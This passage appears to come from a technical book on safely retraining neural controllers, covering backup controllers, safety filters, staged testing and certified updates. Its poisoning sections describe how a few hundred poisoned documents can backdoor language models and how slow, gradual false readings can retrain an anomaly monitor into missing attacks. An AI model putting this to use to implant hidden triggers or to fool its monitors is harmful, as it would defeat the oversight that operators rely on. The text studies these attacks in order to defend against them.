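Mixing new records with a large number of old ones may not make poisoned records harmless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size they tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

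Clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), using small language models and a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The digit network's training data included 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and wrongly labelled 7. The researchers then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had not poisoned in the training data, and counted how often the network classified them as 7.

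| Clean images added to the training data | Patched test digits classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 images of 0 to 4, correctly labelled | 60.5% |
| 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, correctly labelled | 6.2% |

Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake, even after training on the mixture that produced the 60.5 per cent.

The cause resembles the tank's problem with unmeasured rain. In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with the digits 0 to 4, so the network can associate the label 7 with those digits instead of the patch. Clean images of the same digits have their correct labels, so training on them as well teaches the network to associate 7 with the patch. Varied records help a network learn which input causes which effect, including the effect of an attacker's trigger.

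Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model:

strength of the backdoor = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the strength is 3 per cent without clean data. It rises to 76 per cent with 100,000 clean examples of the same task but stays at 3 per cent if they are unrelated. In an experiment with the same numbers of examples, a language model's hidden behaviour went from 0 to 72 per cent of responses to prompts that contained the trigger. The match is not strong evidence for the formula, because the constants were chosen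 for illustration.

The effect occurs only if the poisoned examples carry a mark that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the mark in nine versions of one language-model experiment, the hidden behaviour disappeared from all of them. A replay buffer that mixes old and new records could meet this condition by accident. This would happen if the forged records all came from one new sensor and the network received the sensor's identity as an input, because the old records would lack that identity. Engineers who tested a network trained only on the new batch might then find nothing wrong, so they need to test the network trained on the final mixture, with the new sensor's identity as an input.

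Replaying old records is still useful because it protects against forgetting. Clarke and colleagues also cite studies in which clean data weakened the poison or made no difference. They suggest removing or standardising marks of origin before mixing data, but have not tested this. They tested networks that produced text or labels, not controllers. These networks did not influence the data they later received, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in a control loop.

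### Moving the monitor's baseline

Retraining can accidentally make a monitor less sensitive, and an attacker may try to cause the same loss. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison an autoencoder, the kind of monitor used in the driving simulator, as it retrained on industrial sensor readings. In this first study, the poisoning failed for all ten relevant attacks in recordings from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore.

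Later that year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai published *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), which reported a different result with data from the same testbed. They simulated seven attacks in which false level readings would make a tank overflow or run dry. The attacker controlled one sensor and knew the monitor's weights and retraining schedule. Only readings that had raised no alarm could enter the training data, so the false readings had to change gradually.

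Poisoning hid all seven attacks when the monitor examined two consecutive readings at a time, and the more successful of two methods still hid six when the monitor examined 10 to 30. The contrast with the first study shows that one failed attempt at poisoning is weak evidence that a monitor is secure.

The attacks would be harder to carry out in a working plant. In many tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. Supplying that much data would take so long that ordinary changes in the plant could undo the poisoning, or an operator could notice it. The methods were also too slow to compute the false readings in real time.

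Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences:

- Lowering the alarm limit made poisoning take longer and stopped some attacks. On the testbed data, they could reduce the limit to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. But a tighter limit also keeps readings from a fast, genuine change out of the training data, so the monitor adapts more slowly.
- Examining more readings at a time also made poisoning harder. The monitor's overall detection score fell slightly, from 0.85 with single readings to between 0.82 and 0.83 with 10 to 40.
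- Running two monitors, one with a short window and one with a long one, forced the attacker to deceive both. In a test on artificial signals, poisoning either monitor alone took eight or five false sequences, while poisoning both took 62.

A frozen copy of the original monitor would reveal both slow attacks and accidental shifts, but it would also keep raising alarms after every genuine, lasting change, and someone would have to investigate those alarms.

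### What the defences cost

Authentication lets the receiver check that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody altered it on the way. The check causes little delay, but a plant with only a few authenticated sensors may take longer to collect enough trusted data. An authenticated reading can still be false. Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker might reprogram a sensor or influence it from outside, and that spare sensors often share the same location, protection and supplier. A second sensor is more useful if it measures something different, such as a tank's outflow instead of its level.

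Records of origin show where each reading came from, when it arrived and which versions of the network trained on it. After engineers discover an attack, they can use these records to remove the affected readings and return to an earlier version of the network, but the records do not prevent the attack. Adaptation slows if every reading has to wait for someone to verify its origin. Engineers can keep the records for audits without giving them to the network as inputs, which also keeps the network from receiving the kind of mark that Clarke and colleagues studied.

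A defender can limit the influence of each source or period so that none dominates the training. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, did this using the date of each record, which an attacker usually cannot set directly. They trained a separate classifier on each month's news headlines and categorized new headlines by a vote of the latest 24 classifiers. An attack lasting three months could corrupt at most three votes. They proved that, for a sizeable share of headlines, no attack lasting less than about six to nine months could change the predicted category.

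The same limit also slows adaptation to genuine changes. If a lasting change made the old answer wrong, 13 of the 24 classifiers might have to learn the new answer before they could outvote the rest, which would take 13 months. Voting over shorter periods would adapt faster but protect against only shorter attacks. A controller that predicts a quantity would need to use the median of several predictions instead of a vote, with the same trade-off. Limiting each sensor's influence would not protect the tank if it had only one level sensor.

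Holding back new data gives engineers time to check them, but it delays adaptation by just as long. If nobody checks the data, the delay only postpones the attack's effect. How much harm the delay does also depends on how fast conditions change. When Wang and Feizi trained a classifier on the latest 12 months of headlines instead of the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59 to 26 per cent for world news but rose from 52 to 62 per cent for travel.

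A one-day delay might be harmless in a tank where scale builds up over months, but it would be too long for the gas-separation plant with ageing sorbent. On the F-15, even a ten-second delay would have removed most of the benefit of adapting to a stuck tail surface. Longer security checks are therefore practical on such a machine only if a backup controller can keep it safe while they run.

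## Keeping the plant safe with a backup controller during retraining

The plant has to stay safe while engineers check the data and retrain the network. The Simplex architecture keeps it safe by pairing the neural controller with a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system ran. A retrained network also has to be tested and installed on a running plant.

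### The recoverable region

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple check confirms that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. A controller's action is harder to check because the correct action may be unknown. Simplex therefore checks only whether the backup could still keep the plant safe after the action.

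The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup controller could keep the plant safe. It contains no unsafe states, and a plant that starts inside it stays inside as long as the backup is in control.

Braking gives the simplest example. A vehicle that travels at speed v and can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a braking rate of 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m to stop from full speed. They added 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for blind spots between the sensors. The rover's state is recoverable if

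distance to the nearest obstacle ≥ v²/(2a) + 0.21

which is 0.41 m at full speed and 0.26 m at half speed.

The switch has to act before the rover leaves the recoverable region, so it predicts the rover's state one time step (0.1 seconds) ahead. Suppose the rover is 0.45 m from a rock at full speed and the network's next action would keep it going. The rover is still in the recoverable region, but one step later it would be 0.37 m from the rock and outside the region. If the backup brakes now, the rover stops 0.25 m from the rock, but waiting one more step would bring it to a stop at 0.17 m, which is inside the clearance.

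### The Neural Simplex Architecture

In the original Simplex, the backup stayed in control until someone re-enabled the other controller. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network while the backup runs the plant, then returns control automatically:

1. The network proposes an action, and the switch simulates its effect one step ahead. If the plant would leave the recoverable region, the action is unrecoverable. The backup takes over, and the plant never receives that action.
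2. The network goes into shadow mode, in which it keeps proposing actions that do not reach the plant. A one-step simulation predicts what each proposal would have done, and the result goes into the replay buffer.
3. Each proposal receives a score. For the rover, an unrecoverable action scores −20,000 and reaching the target scores 10,000. Any other step costs one point plus 20 points per metre from the target.
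4. The training algorithm updates the weights once for every time step that the backup is in control.
5. The network regains control when it is unlikely to trip the switch again soon. The rover has to be at least 0.81 m from every obstacle, which is the 0.41 m it needs at full speed plus the 0.4 m it could cover in five steps. For other plants, the switch simulates the network's actions ten steps ahead and returns control if all of them are recoverable.

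The gap between 0.41 and 0.81 m keeps control from switching rapidly between the two controllers. Phan and colleagues also added random variation to the proposals in shadow mode, which made the training data more varied without disturbing the rover.

Phan and colleagues advise against training the network on the backup's actions because the network may learn to imitate the backup's limited performance. They also compared two ways of training networks from scratch to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart. One replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's action, and the other kept the unrecoverable action in the training data with a penalty. After a million training steps, all 1,000 test runs with the first kind of network ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. The second kind produced none in 500 steps. The result was the same with two learning algorithms.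 The first kind of network probably failed because it never learned the consequences of its mistakes.

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) does put the backup's actions in the replay buffer in place of unsafe ones, and reports faster and steadier learning than without a backup. It does not compare this with penalties, so the two results do not directly conflict. The network was also trained beforehand and only added a correction to a conventional controller's output.

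### The rover test

Phan and colleagues trained the rover's network for five million steps, then ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting points among 12 fixed obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of these runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, so the network received that many updates. The researchers then tested four versions of the network without the backup, each from the same 1,000 starting points. A run ended when the rover reached the target, tripped the switch or completed 500 steps.

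| Updates | Runs that tripped the switch | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |

After 20,000 updates the rover tripped the switch less often, but its average score was worse than at the start. The 21 avoided trips and seven extra arrivals should have raised the average by 490 points, but it fell by 832. The penalties for time and distance must therefore have grown by about 1,320 points per run, because the rover was taking longer or staying further from its target. A switch that guards only the recoverable region does not detect such a decline, so behaviour can keep drifting inside the region.

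The final version was better on all four measures. It still tripped the switch in eight runs, so the rover continued to need the backup controller.

More of the original training helped much less. After another 71,000 steps, 108 runs tripped the switch, and after three million, 78 still did. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to where the data came from. Ordinary training starts from random places, while the records collected under the backup come from near the edge of the recoverable region, where the network makes its mistakes. But the 71,000-step comparison matches only the number of updates, not the amount of data. The system added records at every step of its 10,000 runs, or well over a million new records at the average run length in the tests. A fairer comparison is with a million extra steps of ordinary training, after which 108 runs still tripped the switch.

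### The artificial pancreas test

The second test used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The controller set the flow of insulin between meals, and the backup switched the pump off, because the pump has no other way to counteract an overdose. A state counted as recoverable if the patient's glucose would stay above 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off.

Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the first controller, giving it only 107,000 steps. The backup had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the next 9,600. In separate tests without the backup, the first controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained controller did so in none.

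The controller failed every time before retraining, so it had a lot of room to improve, and this result does not show how much retraining would help a competent one. The average score rose from 824 to 2,402, mostly because the runs lasted longer (500 steps instead of 217). The score per step rose by only about a quarter. The paper also reports only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with updating the network at every step while the backup is in control.

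The stated reason for the under-training is that real controllers may perform poorly when the patient differs from the model used in training. The experiments did not include such a mismatch, because the rover, the patient and the pendulum all behaved exactly as the switch's model predicted.

### When the plant model is wrong

An anomaly alarm may mean that the plant no longer matches its model. Almost every part of the Neural Simplex Architecture depends on that model, including the recoverable region, the one-step check, the shadow samples and the ten-step simulation before control returns to the network.

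Suppose ice halves the rover's braking rate. Stopping from full speed now takes 0.4 m, so a rover that starts to brake 0.41 m from a rock ends up 1 cm away instead of 21 cm. On slightly slicker ice it hits the rock. But 0.41 m still counts as a safe distance in the shadow samples, so retraining teaches the network to drive too close. The check before control returns would not reveal the error, because it also assumes the pre-ice braking rate.

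*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) makes this objection to Neural Simplex and similar designs. In its simulation, a four-legged robot crossing uneven, icy ground collided with an obstacle under Neural Simplex but finished the course under the paper's own system. The paper reports one outcome per method, so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

Phan and colleagues proposed to deal with model error by adding techniques from an architecture called L1Simplex. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, developed an extended version, which makes three changes to Simplex:

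- A second monitor estimates how much of the plant's motion the model fails to explain. If the estimate exceeds what is normal for a healthy plant, the backup takes over even though the plant is still well inside its safe region. The estimate allows for the actions actually taken, so a badly behaved network does not distort it.
- The backup adjusts its own actions to cancel the estimated error.
- The region in which the network may operate shrinks by the largest distance that the plant could stray from the model's prediction under the backup.

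In simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, a failure tripled the strength of the disturbances. The monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of 5,000 runs. A slow change would be harder to detect, because its effect could stay within the normal range for a long time.

RSimplex works only if the designer knows in advance how large the model error can become, and allowing for more error shrinks the region where the network can operate. If the rover's designer allowed for braking at half the normal rate, the network would have to keep the rover at least 0.61 m from obstacles at full speed. Allowing for an eighth of the normal rate would raise this distance to 1.81 m. Control would then return to the network only at 2.21 m, but the rover's sensors have a range of 2 m, so the network would never regain control.

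Wang and colleagues also assume that no sensor or actuator fails. If the water tank's only level sensor slips, switching to the backup controller does not help, because the backup receives the same false reading as the network.

### Backups that update their own model

Another approach is to update the backup controller's model when the backup takes over. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), the backup updates its physical model with the latest sensor readings, then recalculates its control law from the updated model. Cao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues use the same idea.

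These systems have some of the best hardware evidence in this area. Cao and colleagues trained a network in simulation to make a four-legged robot walk at 0.6 metres per second, then commanded the real robot to walk at 0.35. Without a backup, the robot broke its safety limits even after 20 further training episodes of 15 seconds each. It stayed within them from the first episode when the backup was running, and it still walked safely when the researchers switched the backup off after 20 episodes (five minutes of walking). In later tests by Mao and colleagues, a similar robot with a backup also coped with kicks, sideways pushes and a load of about four pounds dropped on its back.

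The objection still applies after the model is refreshed. The new readings show the robot's current speed and posture, but a worn motor or an icy floor may still change its response in ways the model leaves out. The safety proofs combine all such effects into an error term and assume it stays within a limit. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may not hold in extreme conditions, so they added a mechanism that estimates the error as the robot moves and tries to compensate for it.

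### Safety filters

A backup replaces the network's action completely, whereas many safety filters change it only as much as necessary. Suppose the network's next action would leave the rover 0.30 m from a rock and moving at 0.6 metres per second. The highest recoverable speed at that distance is

√(2 × 1.6 × (0.30 − 0.21)) ≈ 0.54 metres per second

A filter could slow the rover to about this speed and let it carry on, whereas the backup controller would stop it. The filter interrupts the task less, but it needs a model to work out which actions are safe.

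In *When World Models Lie* (2026), Cao and Bansal studied what happens when that model is wrong. Their filters use networks that predict future camera images in compressed form, and they hand control to a learned safety policy instead of making a small correction. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. Two existing filters that adapt to uncertainty failed to prevent a collision. One measured how much the predictions of several networks differed, but the networks all made the same wrong prediction. The other checked whether the filter's safety estimates were consistent with each other, and they were, because they all came from the same faulty model.

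Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the cameras then show. It sets a margin from recent prediction errors and evaluates an action by the worst outcome within that margin. In their tests, the margin started at a preset maximum and then followed a percentile of the recorded errors, with the 80th percentile as the target. Each error larger than the margin raised the percentile by four points, and each smaller error lowered it by one. About one error in five would therefore exceed the margin in the long run if the preset maximum did not also limit it.

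The researchers also made 480 runs in which a real robot arm replayed recorded movements to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were about two-thirds of a second old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with similar delays and timing errors, one competing filter had the fewest failures, but it often stopped the robot from finishing.

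The new filter reacts only after an error has appeared, and Cao and Bansal say it offers no formal safety guarantee. The filter also corrects only the decision to intervene, but the safety policy that then takes over learned its actions from the same faulty model.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retrains the filter as well. Each round updates the plant model with new data, then trains the filter on simulations from that model until the filter passes an evaluation. The controller trains only after that, with the filter in place. This keeps the filter up to date as the plant changes, but false sensor data could corrupt the filter as well as the controller.

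Tests with random noise are limited evidence that a safety filter can tolerate model error. *V-OCBF* (2025) reports that a ground vehicle's filter lost little safety when noise of up to 20 per cent of the control range was added to its actions. But that noise averaged zero, so its effects would partly cancel from one step to the next, whereas weak brakes reduce every braking action.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

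The rover's backup can stop and wait, but a balanced pendulum would fall over if its backup did the same. Phan and colleagues therefore used a backup that keeps balancing the pendulum. Whether it can recover depends on the combination of position, speed and angle. Their equations give a maximum recoverable tilt of about 9.8 degrees for a stationary pendulum on a stationary cart at the centre of its track, although the safety limit is 15 degrees. If the cart is moving at half a metre per second, the recoverable tilt falls to 3.7 degrees on one side. A backup that must keep acting also depends more on its model, because it has to predict how the plant will respond to every correction.

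Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a simpler backup based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can stabilise. This protects against faults in the main software, but if a damaged wing changes how the aircraft flies, the old control laws may also be inadequate.

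Some backups are safe only for a while. Turning off an insulin pump prevents further overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin indefinitely. Phan and colleagues defined a recoverable state only in terms of low glucose, so a patient whose glucose kept rising under the backup would still have counted as safe.

Even where the backup can run indefinitely, it usually performs worse. In the rover's 456 interrupted runs, the backup was in control for an average of 156 steps (15.6 seconds), longer than the original network's average test run of 139 steps. On Mao and colleagues' simulated icy course, the robot took 55.5 seconds under the backup alone and 45.3 seconds when the network and backup worked together. The backup alone also used 23 per cent more energy.

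Returning control early reduces this cost but leaves less room for the network's next mistake. Cao and colleagues calculate a minimum stay from how quickly the backup brings the plant toward a safe target. If a measure of the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, reducing it to a tenth takes

ln(0.1) / ln(0.8) ≈ 10.3

so the backup needs 11 steps. That calculation also relies on the backup's model. If the plant has changed more than the designer allowed for, the network could regain control while the plant is still close to the edge of the region.

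## Testing and certifying an update before it takes control

While a backup controller or the previous version runs the plant, engineers can test the retrained network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends releasing a learned controller in stages, each of which exposes the plant to a little more risk than the last. A typical sequence looks like this:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
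|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set of rare and dangerous cases | Forgotten skills, errors in known hazards | Hazards nobody listed, errors that build up through feedback |
| Closed-loop simulation | Instability, collisions, slow drift | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Shadow mode | Bad responses to real sensors and real conditions | States that the new controller's own actions would cause |
| Limited authority | Effects of real feedback on a small scale | Faults that the limits suppress |
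| Full authority | Long-term behaviour in service | Rare failures, until they happen |

Throughout the last two stages, engineers keep an earlier version ready so that they can roll back to it.

### What each stage can detect

A fixed test set takes little compute to run, and because every version faces the same tests, it shows whether an update has lost an ability. It also covers conditions that random testing seldom reaches. If a robot meets an icy floor in one run out of 10,000, then 30,000 random runs will include ice only about three times.

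Testing the network by itself can mislead, as it did with TaxiNet. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, analysed two networks for the same kind of taxiing task. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. The aircraft still taxied satisfactorily with either network, because the controller tolerated the errors in their estimates. The training set also contained only normal runs down the runway, with no aircraft entering halfway along, and a test set drawn from the same runs would miss that case too.

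Closed-loop simulation includes the feedback between the controller and the plant. But if a change in the plant triggered the retraining, the simulator may be out of date too, in which case engineers have to correct it before relying on the result.

Shadow mode uses the real plant, but another controller determines which states the plant visits. In the earlier example, the plant's deviation x grows by 20 per cent a step if left alone. A controller that applies −0.210x is stable, and one that applies −0.189x is not. If the first runs the plant while the second is in shadow mode, their actions always differ by 10 per cent, and both actions shrink toward zero as the deviation dies away. The log shows a slightly gentler controller, but none of the growing deviations that it would have caused if it had been running the plant.

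Giving the new controller limited authority tests it with feedback from the real plant. A website can try an update on a small share of its users, but a single plant cannot be divided that way. Engineers can instead restrict the new controller to certain conditions, cap how far its actions depart from the old controller's, or mix the two controllers' actions. Suppose a quarter of each action comes from the unstable controller and the rest from the stable one. Each step then multiplies the deviation by about 0.995, and the plant stays stable until the new controller's share reaches about 48 per cent. The trial would pass, but the plant would become unstable once the new controller had full authority. During the trial, deviations would take 146 steps to halve, compared with 69 under the stable controller alone. Engineers will notice this warning only if they measure how fast the plant recovers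 as well as whether it stays within its limits.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a staged release on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of updates. When new versions took over immediately, the arm completed 72.9 per cent of its tasks, but by the last round 60 per cent of the activations were unsafe. With staged release, it completed 67.4 per cent, with no unsafe activations. Shadow mode found 40 per cent of the regressions that isolated tests had missed. However, the experiment included only the four kinds of fault that the checks were designed to find, so staged release may not prevent unsafe activations caused by other faults.

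### Rollback and its limits

Rollback worked in 79.8 per cent of the cases in which the arm's behaviour drifted after an update. A related paper, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), notes one reason rollback can fail, which is that it restores the old weights but not the conditions in which they worked. If scale has narrowed the tank's drain, the old network will bring back the errors that set off the alarm. A verified backup controller may then be better than the previous network.

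A rollback also requires detecting that one is needed. In the same paper, the researchers tested two defences on 12 deliberately damaged versions. A test before release stopped all 12, though the researchers note that its calibration nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5 per cent of the undamaged versions. A detector that monitored for a drop in performance after release caught nine. All three misses came from the same training run, which suggests that the 12 cases were not fully independent.

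The study also shows how a useless system can pass a badly chosen release criterion. A safety filter removed at least 98 per cent of violations on five of six robot tasks, mostly by discarding the robot's actions. The robot then completed none of the tasks. The criterion counted only violations, so a robot could get a perfect score by standing still.

The design by He and Schumann can phase out one controller gradually to avoid a jolt during the handover, and it includes rules against switching back and forth.

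### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n

which is the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence. To show that failures occur in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000.

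The runs also have to include each operating condition about as often as it occurs in service. Passing 100 hand-picked dangerous cases is valuable, but it does not give a failure rate. If every run uses the same simulator and its friction value is wrong, more runs will not correct the error but will make engineers more confident in the result.

Comparing two versions requires a different calculation. For a 5 per cent two-sided test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference,

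runs per version ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Telling 1.5 per cent from 1 per cent takes about 7,700 runs per version. Large differences are much cheaper to detect. *Physical AI* gives about 356 trials per version for success rates of 60 and 70 per cent, which is still a lot of work on a real robot.

Engineers can reduce the number of test scenarios they need by running the old and new versions through the same simulated scenarios and counting only those in which exactly one version fails. In the best case for this method, the new version fails in every scenario where the old one did and in an extra 0.5 per cent of all scenarios. About 1,600 shared scenarios are then enough to distinguish a 1.5 per cent failure rate from a 1 per cent rate.

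Engineers can also stop testing early once the result is clear, but only with a test designed for it, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test raises the chance of a false result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops such a test for robots, and *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32 per cent for a method of this kind. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends early stopping to measures richer than success or failure. For the tank, engineers could record how close the water came to the rim in each run. A run in which it came within a centimetre is informative even though nothing spilled. Estimating the spill rate from near misses, however, requires an assumption about how often higher water levels occur.

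### Why frequent retraining multiplies the work

Each simulated taxi run in He and Schumann's study took about three minutes, so one simulator would need about two months to complete 30,000 runs. If engineers retrained a controller every week and tested each update with 30,000 runs, they would need 1.56 million runs a year, or nine simulators running continuously.

Test results from one version of a controller do not carry over to the next, because the same training method can produce controllers of very different quality. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, one training method's best success rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent, depending only on the random numbers used in training.

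More updates also mean more chances for a bad one to pass testing. A controller that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 test runs without a failure. If retraining produced such a controller every week, two or three a year would pass. Engineers increase this risk if they keep retraining until a version passes.

Small losses are the hardest to detect. Suppose each update raises the failure rate by 0.05 percentage points, starting from 1 per cent. Detecting the first increase takes about 640,000 runs per version, which nobody is likely to do. After ten updates the rate is 1.5 per cent, and detecting the difference from the original version takes only 7,700 runs per version. Keeping the original for comparison therefore lets testers measure the accumulated loss, and it also guards against a moving baseline.

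### Certifying a region of weights in advance

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, propose a way to avoid retesting every update. They calculate a region around the current weights in which every possible network meets a chosen requirement, and then keep all later updates inside it. They call this region a locally invariant domain. The requirement is

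average loss on the old task ≤ δ, for every set of weights in the region

where δ is a limit that the engineers choose. In the experiments, the loss was the share of wrong answers.

The method looks for a large region. A region containing only the current weights would qualify if they meet the requirement, but it would leave no room to learn. Searching every possible shape is impractical, so the researchers mainly use boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit.

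Interval arithmetic bounds the worst result that any controller in a box can produce, where a box is a range of values for each weight. Take a controller with two weights, u = −w₁·w₂·x, on the plant whose deviation grows by 20 per cent a step without control. If w₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and w₂ between 0.8 and 1.2, their product lies between 0.32 and 0.72. Each step then multiplies the deviation by between 0.48 and 0.88, so every controller in the box is stable, and this is established without testing them individually. For a larger network, the calculation proceeds layer by layer for each stored example and takes at most about four times as much computing as running the network normally.

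To find a large box, the algorithm works with the expression

size of box + λ · (δ − worst-case average loss)

The search repeatedly adjusts the box to increase this total. Whenever the worst-case loss exceeds δ, it also raises λ, which penalizes the excess more heavily and tends to shrink the box. The share of wrong answers changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth substitute. A final calculation checks the finished box against the actual share of wrong answers.

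When training moves the weights out of the box, projection returns them to the nearest point inside by clipping each weight to its limits. If training moves the two weights above to 0.3 and 1.1, projection raises the first to 0.4 and leaves the second unchanged. The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new data, which could make it useful for the change plans that some regulators approve in advance. Even poisoned records could not push the loss on the old task above δ, though they could still train the network to behave harmfully in situations the requirement does not cover.

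Each earlier task gets its own box, and later updates must stay where all the boxes overlap. If one task limits w₁ to between 0.4 and 0.6 and another to between 0.5 and 0.9, only 0.5 to 0.6 remains. Adding tasks can never enlarge the overlap, and it may eventually leave no room for learning. If engineers have kept data from the earlier tasks, they can compute a new box around the current weights, which restores some room for updates.

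The stored examples are only a sample of the old task, so the measured loss has to stay below δ by a margin. For a loss between 0 and 1, the margin is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of independent examples and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. The examples must play no part in the search for the box. With β at 5 per cent, 10,000 examples require a margin of 1.2 percentage points. A margin of 0.01 points, fine enough for failures that occur once in 10,000 runs, would require 150 million. The certificate can therefore protect typical performance but not rule out rare failures.

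### The price in new learning

The researchers first tested the method on handwritten digits, which a small network learned two at a time. In the hardest version, the network had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far. The method's average accuracy was competitive with standard methods for reducing forgetting, including elastic weight consolidation, and unlike them, it guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

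The guarantee made new learning difficult. In a separate test of the hardest version, with only two pairs of digits, the basic box allowed just 20 per cent accuracy on the second pair. Freezing the 5 per cent of weights that mattered most to the first pair raised this to 39 per cent. The best result, 73 per cent, came from using a sample of the second pair to decide which weights most needed freedom to change. Even then, accuracy had a standard deviation of at least 15 percentage points between runs.

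After an anomaly alarm, engineers may well have a sample from the changed plant, so they could realistically use the best version. But they would have to compute the box after the change, which loses part of the advantage of certifying updates in advance.

The largest box was not the most useful, because as the search went on, it widened the limits on weights that hardly affected the output and left the important weights almost fixed. The researchers therefore saved several boxes from earlier in the search and chose among them during training.

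Interval arithmetic also becomes less precise in deep networks, because it combines worst cases that may never occur together and the overestimate grows from layer to layer. This can leave the early layers with almost no freedom to change. For photographs, the researchers trained an 18-layer network on the first task and then updated only its final part. For hate speech and the sentiment of reviews and posts in several languages, they certified a single layer on top of frozen language models. These updates sometimes did slightly worse on the new data but kept a useful guarantee on the old data.

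The computing time was modest. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

### From average accuracy to a stable loop

None of these tests involved a plant, and good average performance on old data does not establish that a closed loop is stable. Suppose engineers require the new controller's actions to match the old one's on stored records, with an average squared difference below 0.00001. The plant was well controlled, so the deviation x in those records never exceeds 0.1. The unstable controller −0.189x then differs from the stable −0.210x by at most 0.0021. The squared difference is at most 0.0000044, less than half the limit, so the unstable controller passes the test.

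Like the penalty on important weights, a guarantee based on old records can also block a correction that a changed plant needs.

A certified region for a controller would need a requirement on the control loop itself, as in the two-weight example. Checking that requirement takes a model of the plant, and for a large network the intervals would tend to widen at every simulated step as well as in every layer.

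Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, use sampling instead of interval arithmetic. Their network adds a correction, initially zero, to a verified backup controller. After each proposed update, the algorithm simulates the new controller in a set of safety-critical scenarios and measures how close it comes to violating the safety conditions. The algorithm uses recent measurements to estimate which nearby weights are safe, then replaces the proposed weights with the closest safe ones under that estimate. If the resulting controller still fails a scenario, the algorithm makes the estimate more cautious and tries again.

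The test used a simulated mass that a force pushes along a line, and a deliberately harmful teacher for the network to imitate. The teacher lost control from a large share of starting states. The trained network moved toward the teacher's behaviour but still recovered from the states that the backup could handle. The proof assumes that the safety measures vary smoothly with the weights, within limits that the algorithm can only estimate. The algorithm also checks only the chosen scenarios, which gives weaker assurance of safety than a guarantee for every state would.

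### Re-verifying a Lyapunov certificate

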